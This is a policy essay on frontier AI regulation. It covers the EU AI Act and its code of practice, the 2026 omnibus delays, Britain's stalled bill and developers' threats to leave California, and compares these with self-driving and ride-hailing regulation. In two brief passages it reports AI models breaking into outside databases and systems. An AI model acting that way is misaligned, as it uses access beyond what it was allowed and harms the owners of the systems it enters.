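Arizona kept its self-driving rules loose partly because companies could easily move their test cars elsewhere. An AI developer gains much less by moving. The European Union's AI Act applies in 27 countries and covers any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. To escape the law, a developer would have to stop selling to Europeans. Even so, three European governments tried to soften the rules for general-purpose models in 2023, the EU delayed other parts of the law in 2026, and Britain has repeatedly postponed its own AI bill.

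### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, would be "high-risk", so its maker would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A model that could rank applicants, write poems and draft contracts did not clearly fit this scheme. In December 2022 national governments agreed to extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular, the European Parliament voted for separate duties to reduce risks and disclose copyrighted training material.

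OpenAI, Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that use a model for high-risk purposes, as OpenAI had urged in private lobbying in 2022. This would have left developers' customers with duties they could not always meet. A ten-person company that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model can test the tool for bias, but it cannot see what OpenAI trained the model on. The final Act partly solves this by requiring developers to give such customers technical information.

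### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

The most serious challenge came late in the negotiations. At a meeting on November 9, 2023, officials from several countries opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Later that month, a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

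France and Germany each had an entrant to protect. SAP and Bosch had funded Germany's Aleph Alpha, and Cédric O, a former minister close to President Emmanuel Macron, led the lobbying for France's Mistral (Fortune, 2023). Both companies feared that heavy regulation would hold them back. They had far less money than OpenAI or Google, so a fixed compliance cost would have hurt them more.

But Parliament had offered to bind only the largest developers at first, most of them American. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the three governments rejected this because customers might trust the exempt European companies less. They wanted one code for everyone, with no penalties at first. That would have spared OpenAI and Google from binding duties too, so it is hard to justify as help for small companies. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site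 on constitutional law, objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises.

Negotiators agreed on a text for the AI Act in December 2023. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the Act as it now stands.

| Subject | The three governments' paper | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies that sign a code | Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU |
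| Duties for all models | Publish a description of the model | Keep technical documents, respect copyright law, summarize the training data |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| Penalties | None at first | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that threshold and Mistral's models of the time far below the threshold. Mistral thus failed to stop binding rules but initially avoided the most expensive ones. The Act also spares most open-weight models below the threshold some of the paperwork. Two months after negotiators agreed on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians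 who had defended Mistral as a European alternative to American companies.

The European threshold is one-tenth of California's. It probably covers many of the Claude models that were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and so fall outside SB 53's main duties. The Commission can also designate a capable model below the threshold. It can change the threshold unless Parliament or the national governments object, whereas only the legislature can change California's.

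### A voluntary code backed by fines

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. A company can refuse to sign, but it must then show in another way that it obeys the law.

About 26 companies signed the code of practice at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although they had wanted a code instead of a law and this one has legal backing. The Commission's list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes no major Chinese developer.

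Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Meta had an interest in avoiding the code because of its open-weight models, but refusing to sign did not free it from the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and considered the other rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). A company that only wanted to avoid safety work would probably not have signed that chapter. The disclosure and copyright rules may have threatened xAI's business more than the safety rules did.

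Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government accused the European Commission of forcing US companies to sign the code. There was some truth in this, since signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. But few companies would have signed a voluntary code that brought no advantage.

### What the digital omnibus delayed

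In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act through a "digital omnibus", a single law that amends several others. Talks stalled in April 2026 over how the Act should apply to products already covered by their own safety laws, according to Mondaq (2026). The final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, took effect in late July, a few days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

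| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
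| Ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without consent or of child abuse | None | December 2026 |

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. This is plausible, since a company that makes hiring software would have had to prove compliance before anyone had finished the standards for doing so. But EU institutions had set the original deadline and were responsible for much of the preparation.

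The delay also gives established products an advantage. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 would qualify for this exemption, while a competing tool launched in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. The omnibus gave incumbents 16 more months to launch products under the old rules. But software changes often, so many of these exemptions may not last long.

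The omnibus's other changes loosen the Act in some places and tighten it in others. It exempted machinery from most of the Act, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. It softened a duty to train staff about AI, and it gave the Commission's AI Office more power over products that developers build on their own models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because most of the high-risk requirements will still take effect.

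The EU's rules for frontier models became enforceable on schedule on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, far more than under SB 53. But the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

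The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. The newsletter also reports on an open letter from campaign groups and researchers that urged the Commission to go further, because the strictest duties still depend on what developers say about themselves.

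### Do companies follow European rules elsewhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for companies around the world without other governments' agreement. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be too large to abandon, and the regulator must have the expertise to make rules and the will to make strict ones. The rules must protect something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. A company must also find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate European version. As with the California effect, other governments may later copy the rules.

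Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, so it will probably run the same safety tests for Europeans and Americans. It can much more easily treat Europe separately when it reports incidents, handles copyright complaints or releases features.

There is little direct evidence that the Act has changed how companies behave outside Europe. The leading developers publish safety frameworks worldwide, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all started doing so before the code existed. The best sign of a Brussels effect is OpenAI's request that California accept the European code in place of the state's own rules. OpenAI evidently preferred one standard to two, though it was also trying to avoid a new law there.

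DW's *Europe's AI bosses sound warning on soaring compliance costs* (2024) describes how Apple and Meta kept some of their newest AI out of the EU. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 percent in the EU.

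The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. That finding is reassuring but limited, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable. The researchers also had to infer companies' reasons from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its product isn't ready.

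Leaving the EU would be far more expensive than delaying a product there. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, and a 20% profit margin. By leaving, it would give up $2 billion a year in profit to avoid a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, and obeying the law would probably cost much less than either. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

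Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the US government cut off global access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026. Europeans lost access as a result, and weaker European rules would not have prevented this.

### Britain keeps postponing its bill

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In June, it reported that they would wait at least another year to write a broader bill that also covered copyright.

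The government has since sent mixed signals. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". The same month, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.

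Reynolds mainly worried that Britain might lose access to frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). GovAI's data give this fear little support. Britain never had to wait for the highest-ranked model. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could use the model from the first day.

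Officials have a stronger reason to worry about the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. They fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a new regulator. Developers grant this access voluntarily, so they could withdraw it without losing any customers. But voluntary access is also an argument for a law, because a government that relies on it cannot easily offend the companies that grant it. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

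### Has any developer left California?

AI companies have hinted at leaving California, but no frontier developer is known to have moved because of a safety law. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, and Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices over regulatory uncertainty. Senator Scott Wiener replied that moving would be pointless, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's warning was never tested. SB 53 later became law, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

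The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over state scrutiny of the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit. OpenAI said it had no plans to move. States compete for data centers, but building one in Texas does not exempt a developer from a California law on the models it sells.

### Three causes that look alike

A government may weaken a rule to attract companies, to help a domestic one, or in response to a threat from another government. It may use the same language about innovation in all three cases, so it helps to look at who benefits and the order of events.

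| Cause | Who benefits | What comes first | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for firms | Companies that could credibly go elsewhere | A threat to leave or an offer to invest | Most of the relief goes to companies that cannot leave |
| Support for a national champion | A domestic developer | That developer's lobbying, or public investment in it | Its foreign rivals gain as much |
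| Pressure from another government | Companies from that country | A threat of tariffs or lost access | The rules that country dislikes most survive |

The 2023 paper looks mostly like support for national champions, because France and Germany changed their position after their own companies lobbied them. But this explanation is incomplete, because the paper's proposal would also have helped American rivals, and Italy had no developer as prominent as Mistral. A clearer sign of support for national champions would be if the compute threshold were raised to just above the amount used to train Mistral's largest model.

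Unfinished standards and complaints from European industry explain the EU's delay better than American pressure or competition for frontier developers does. The United States did put pressure on the EU. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. But the omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place and gave most of its relief to makers and users of high-risk systems, many of which are European companies that would find it hard to leave.

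Foreign pressure would be harder to detect in enforcement, because the Commission can choose not to open a case. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU renewed its push for global AI rules after the November elections weakened Trump. If the Commission also began to fine American developers for conduct it had known about for months, that would suggest it had been holding back, though the fines might only mean that a small office had finished its first investigations. Comparing how the Commission treats American, Chinese and European developers that commit similar violations would be more informative.

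If the Guardian's account is right, foreign pressure best explains Britain's delay in early 2025. Its current position reflects both that pressure and a fear that companies will withhold models or early access. If Congress passed a law requiring frontier developers to accept independent audits, Britain could adopt the same requirement with little risk of angering Washington or driving companies away. If ministers still refused, fear of losing access would be a much less convincing explanation for their position.

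## How far does the self-driving record apply to transformative AI?

Commentators draw two opposite lessons for AI from self-driving cars. Some argue that Congress delayed a life-saving technology when it failed to pass a light national law in 2017, and that a patchwork of state laws could now delay AI. Others argue that regulators could step in after crashes only because they had kept the power to do so, and that AI needs similar oversight. Both arguments depend on what happened with cars and on how closely AI resembles them.

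### Did the failure of the 2017 bills cost lives?

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue against delay in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. More than 278,000 people died in American traffic between 2018 and 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the 2017 bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but they believe introducing self-driving cars sooner would have saved many lives. They blame safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers for the bills' failure.

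The argument assumes that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and the evidence for this is now fairly good, at least for Waymo. But in 2017 there was no commercial driverless service to study. A national law would also have given Uber and Cruise the same freedom as Waymo, and both later had disastrous crashes.

The argument also holds only if the bills would have put many more of these cars on the road. Texas is a useful test because its 2017 law required no state permit. When the state began enforcing a stricter law almost nine years later, Waymo and Tesla together had registered only 619 robotaxis there. The technology and its cost were probably bigger obstacles than regulation.

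The House bill's most generous provision would have let each manufacturer put 275,000 exempt vehicles on the road over four years. Suppose one company had used the whole allowance, each car had replaced 50,000 miles of human driving a year, and none had ever had a fatal crash. At a national rate of 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have prevented about 183 of the roughly 40,000 annual U.S. road deaths. Ten such companies could have prevented about 1,830, but no company had a fleet ready. The delay did hurt companies with unusual designs, such as Zoox.

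Frazier and Thierer also say the bills left "plenty of space for state action". If so, passing them would not have removed many obstacles.

Frazier and Thierer advise Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models. They cite more than 1,500 pending AI proposals, but most bills never become law. Delay could do harm if, for example, a state kept hospitals from using a system that diagnoses patients better than doctors do. But that rule would govern use, and their first request is to block rules about development. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks but does not make them wait for approval. AI also has no equivalent of the national crash rate for judging whether a new model makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

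### Did oversight make the roads safer?

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, draws the opposite lesson in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argues that engineers cannot predict how these systems will fail. For example, by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking hard for no obvious reason. She opposes a ban or pause, but she thinks companies should not police themselves, so she wants agencies to issue permits and limit where and how companies use AI.

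Cummings links at least 25 deaths to AI in vehicles, but this count is weak evidence about robotaxis because it includes driver-assistance systems, which still need a human driver. Cummings's comparison between a language model that might produce nonsense and a car that could kill someone is also dated, because AI models have since broken into outside databases.

Cummings does not say whether states or the federal government should regulate. Brooks, of the Center for Auto Safety, argued for states in January 2026, telling Congress that some of its proposals would eliminate state and local laws that protect road users. Waymo's record partly supports this argument. By July 2026 the company had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal. The recall had not fully solved the problem, and when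 similar incidents followed in November, California could bar Waymo from its freeways without waiting for the federal government.

This is good evidence for having more than one regulator, but the other one does not have to be a state. Arizona had all the power it needed to question Uber before the fatal crash in Tempe and did not use it. More importantly, acting after an accident works only if the first accidents are small enough to learn from, and AI regulators cannot count on that.

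### Where AI differs from cars

| Feature | Self-driving cars | Frontier AI | Likely effect in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the harm | Police, passengers and passers-by | Sometimes only the developer | Capture more likely |
| Where harm falls | Mostly in the state that allowed the car | Anywhere | Race to loosen rules more likely |
| Whether harm can be undone | A regulator can take a fleet off the road | Nobody can recall published weights | Capture harder to correct |
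| Whether a state can exclude the product | Yes, by refusing permits or registration | Only with difficulty, because people use it online | Race less likely, capture more likely |
| Speed of change | Definitions last several years | Thresholds can go out of date in about two years | Capture more likely, but each rule matters for less time |
| Who holds safety data | Companies, police, insurers and NHTSA | Mostly developers | Capture more likely |
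| Time for an entrant to become an incumbent | About a decade | A few years | Capture more likely |
| Who can block a bill | Trial lawyers, unions, cities and senators | State officials, unions, safety groups and senators | Capture more likely on narrow technical bills |

A state that allows dangerous robotaxis bears most of the injuries itself. If an AI disaster harmed Americans evenly, California would bear only about 12 percent of the damage, its share of the population, while collecting much of the tax that frontier developers and their employees pay. That gives California a reason to be lax. But a developer cannot escape California's rules by moving, because the state can still exclude its product, and no developer is known to have left over a safety law. So far, the power to exclude products seems to have affected the regulatory race more than the incentive to be lax.

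Capture is the greater worry. Public anger after an accident can break up a comfortable relationship between a company and its regulator, but only if the public hears about the accident. California's frontier law does not require developers to report most break-ins by their models if nobody is hurt. Outsiders can test a released model more easily than Waymo's software, which limits the developers' advantage somewhat, but they cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

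Fast change makes regulators depend more on companies for technical advice. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, gives an example from SB 1047, which would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The note cites a projection that the price of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady percentage rate of decline, the price would drop below $100 million in about 16 months, and the bill would then no longer have covered models just above the computing threshold. State officials could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million one.

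The speed of AI development also limits what a company can gain from regulatory capture. A definition written to suit one developer's models may be useless to it two years later, so the developer would have to keep getting the definition rewritten. By contrast, GM's definition of a manufacturer could have protected carmakers for much longer.

AI companies also acquired money and influence early. Google spent about a decade developing self-driving cars before it had a commercial driverless service. OpenAI's chief executive was advising senators on regulation about six months after the company released ChatGPT. That gives governments much less time to learn in Callander's race between learning and lobbying. But the richest AI companies disagree with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI's president have funded opposing political networks, which makes it harder for any one company to write the rules.

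### Uber and Lyft operated first

Ride-hailing companies also started selling rides before governments had written rules for them. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) describe how Uber successfully disregarded existing taxi rules in the United States instead of getting them repealed, and how governments then regulated it separately from taxis. Collier, Dubal and Carter call this "challenger capture", because the new company gained more influence over its rules than the taxi industry had.

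Ride-hailing laws spread faster than self-driving laws. Between 2013 and May 2017, 45 state legislatures passed rules for "transportation network companies", the new legal category for services such as Uber and Lyft, according to Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017). Self-driving laws had reached 43 states by March 2026, fifteen years after Nevada passed its law. One likely reason is that Uber and Lyft already had passengers and drivers who would notice if the service disappeared.

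Many of the ride-hailing laws overrode city rules. Mobility Lab, a transport research group, cites an August 2017 count in which 33 states explicitly preempted local regulation and seven more did so partly. *Uber State Interference* (2018), by the workers' rights group National Employment Law Project, counted 41 states and attributed the companies' success to lobbying, ultimatums and campaigns that enlisted customers. The group opposes these laws, but its count is close to the 2017 total.

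*Uber Über Regulation?* examined the 40 largest American cities and found that 31 of them (77.5 percent) had approved ride-hailing. Established interest groups limited acceptance only somewhat. In most large cities, then, ride-hailing companies did not need a state law to operate legally. The benefit of a state law was that it protected them from conditions a city might impose.

### What happened to the safety duties

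The state laws often added basic safety duties. New York's 2017 rules for areas outside New York City required criminal background checks, a minimum driver age of 19, and liability and supplementary insurance for each vehicle, according to Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*. Early laws in six states, including Texas at first, dealt only with insurance, which was a real gap because personal car policies often exclude driving for paying passengers.

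But the laws could also remove stricter local requirements. Austin required fingerprint checks of drivers, and Uber and Lyft stopped operating there in May 2016. They returned after Texas passed a statewide law in 2017 that overrode the city's rules. A fingerprint identifies a driver more reliably than a name does, although criminal records can be incomplete either way. Researchers can't tell from counts of preemption laws whether passengers became less safe. They would need to compare assaults and crashes in Austin before and after the change with those in cities whose rules stayed the same.

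States could have set a minimum and let cities add to it, as Illinois did. Its law, quoted in OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation*, prohibits local governments from regulating the companies less restrictively than the state does but does not bar them from being stricter. In 2015, Arizona prohibited cities and counties from regulating the companies except as airport operators, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Gig Economy*.

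The order of events in AI looks more like ride-hailing than self-driving. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost three years before California enacted its first frontier AI law. AI companies have also asked a higher level of government to override a lower one, as Uber and Lyft did. A developer could copy their Austin tactic by withdrawing a model from a state and waiting for users there to complain.

The results have differed, partly because Uber and Lyft could win one state at a time, usually with a simple majority in each chamber. AI companies need Congress, where an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. The new legal category of "transportation network company" also exempted ride-hailing companies from many taxi rules, while the category of "frontier developer" imposes duties that other software companies do not have. Self-driving cars remain the better comparison when regulators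 have to judge software they do not fully understand. Neither the ride-hailing nor the self-driving industry has had to deal with a single failure that could harm millions of people.

### The two preemption fights side by side

| | Self-driving cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| First major proposal | The 2017 bills, with limits on state rules and higher caps on exempt vehicles | The 2025 moratorium on enforcing state AI laws |
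| Offered in exchange | Safety reports, with no wait for federal review | No federal safety duties |
| Main opponents | Several Democratic senators, trial lawyers, the Teamsters and cities | State attorneys general, governors and senators from both parties, and safety groups |
| House proposal in 2026 | A safety case, which NHTSA sees if it asks | Published frameworks, audits and a federal power to suspend models |
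| Still in force in December 2026 | State permits and traffic laws, federal recalls and crash reporting | California's frontier law, with New York's and Illinois's due in 2027, and general state laws |

Supporters of the two 2026 bills use very similar language. The head of the self-driving industry's association praised "clear rules" and "regulatory certainty", according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, promised AI developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Both industries want certainty, which Congress could provide as easily with a strict rule as with a weak one.

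The AI bill gained support as it changed, while the car bill lost its Democratic sponsor. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft of the AI bill because it would have kept states from passing even light transparency rules. The group endorsed the new version after the sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to Lori Trahan's office in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Trahan, who sponsors the bill, has a reason to publicize the endorsement, but the group did change its position. Debbie Dingell, who withdrew her sponsorship of the car bill, still expected a bipartisan law eventually, Smart Cities Dive reports.

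Narrowing a bill can also divide its opponents. Many of the groups that fought the AI moratorium cared most about children, consumers, privacy or artists. Once a bill leaves those subjects to the states, fewer organizations have a strong reason to block it, and those that remain may have trouble winning better audits or a lower compute threshold. Trial lawyers and the Teamsters, by contrast, had something to lose from almost any self-driving bill. That made a federal self-driving law harder to pass, including one that mainly suited the companies.

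A failed federal bill leaves a larger gap in AI than in self-driving. When the self-driving bills failed, NHTSA kept its existing powers over defects, recalls and crash reports. No federal statute gives an agency comparable powers over frontier models. Preempting state law without replacing it would therefore remove a larger share of existing protection in AI than it would have in self-driving. For the same reason, safety groups have more to gain from a federal AI law, if it imposes strong duties.

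### The problem with choosing cases afterwards

Self-driving cars and ride-hailing attract attention partly because their companies became famous and their political fights left good records. A company that lobbied for a law and then disappeared would be much harder to find. Writers who already know the outcome can also choose a case to suit their argument. Someone worried about overregulation might choose Britain's Red Flag Acts, which made a person walk ahead of early road vehicles, while someone worried about weak rules might choose steamboat boiler explosions.

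*Boiler Wrecks* uses both examples, along with the American food laws of 1906, and concludes that early rules succeed only when they include technical expertise, central oversight and ways to adapt. These recommendations are sensible, but the cases were selected because the rules had failed to prevent harm or had caused it. If five early laws failed and all five lacked expert staff, expertise would seem to matter, unless five successful laws had also lacked it.

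*Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018) provides a partial check by comparing Uber's reception in the United States, Germany and Sweden. The three countries responded very differently, and the main conflict in each was over a different issue. Uber's technology alone therefore cannot explain its success in American state legislatures. American institutions and the groups that Uber's arrival mobilized must also have mattered.

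The 43 American states with self-driving laws provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. They are not independent tests, because the same companies lobbied many of them and legislators copied one another's bills. Cars and AI also differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Texas tightened its self-driving rules after companies had arrived, so competition between states does not always loosen them. But estimating how often companies capture early rules would require a list of new technologies chosen before anyone looked at how their laws turned out. The list might include drones, electric scooters and home genetic tests, along with technologies whose first laws caused so little trouble that nobody has written about them.
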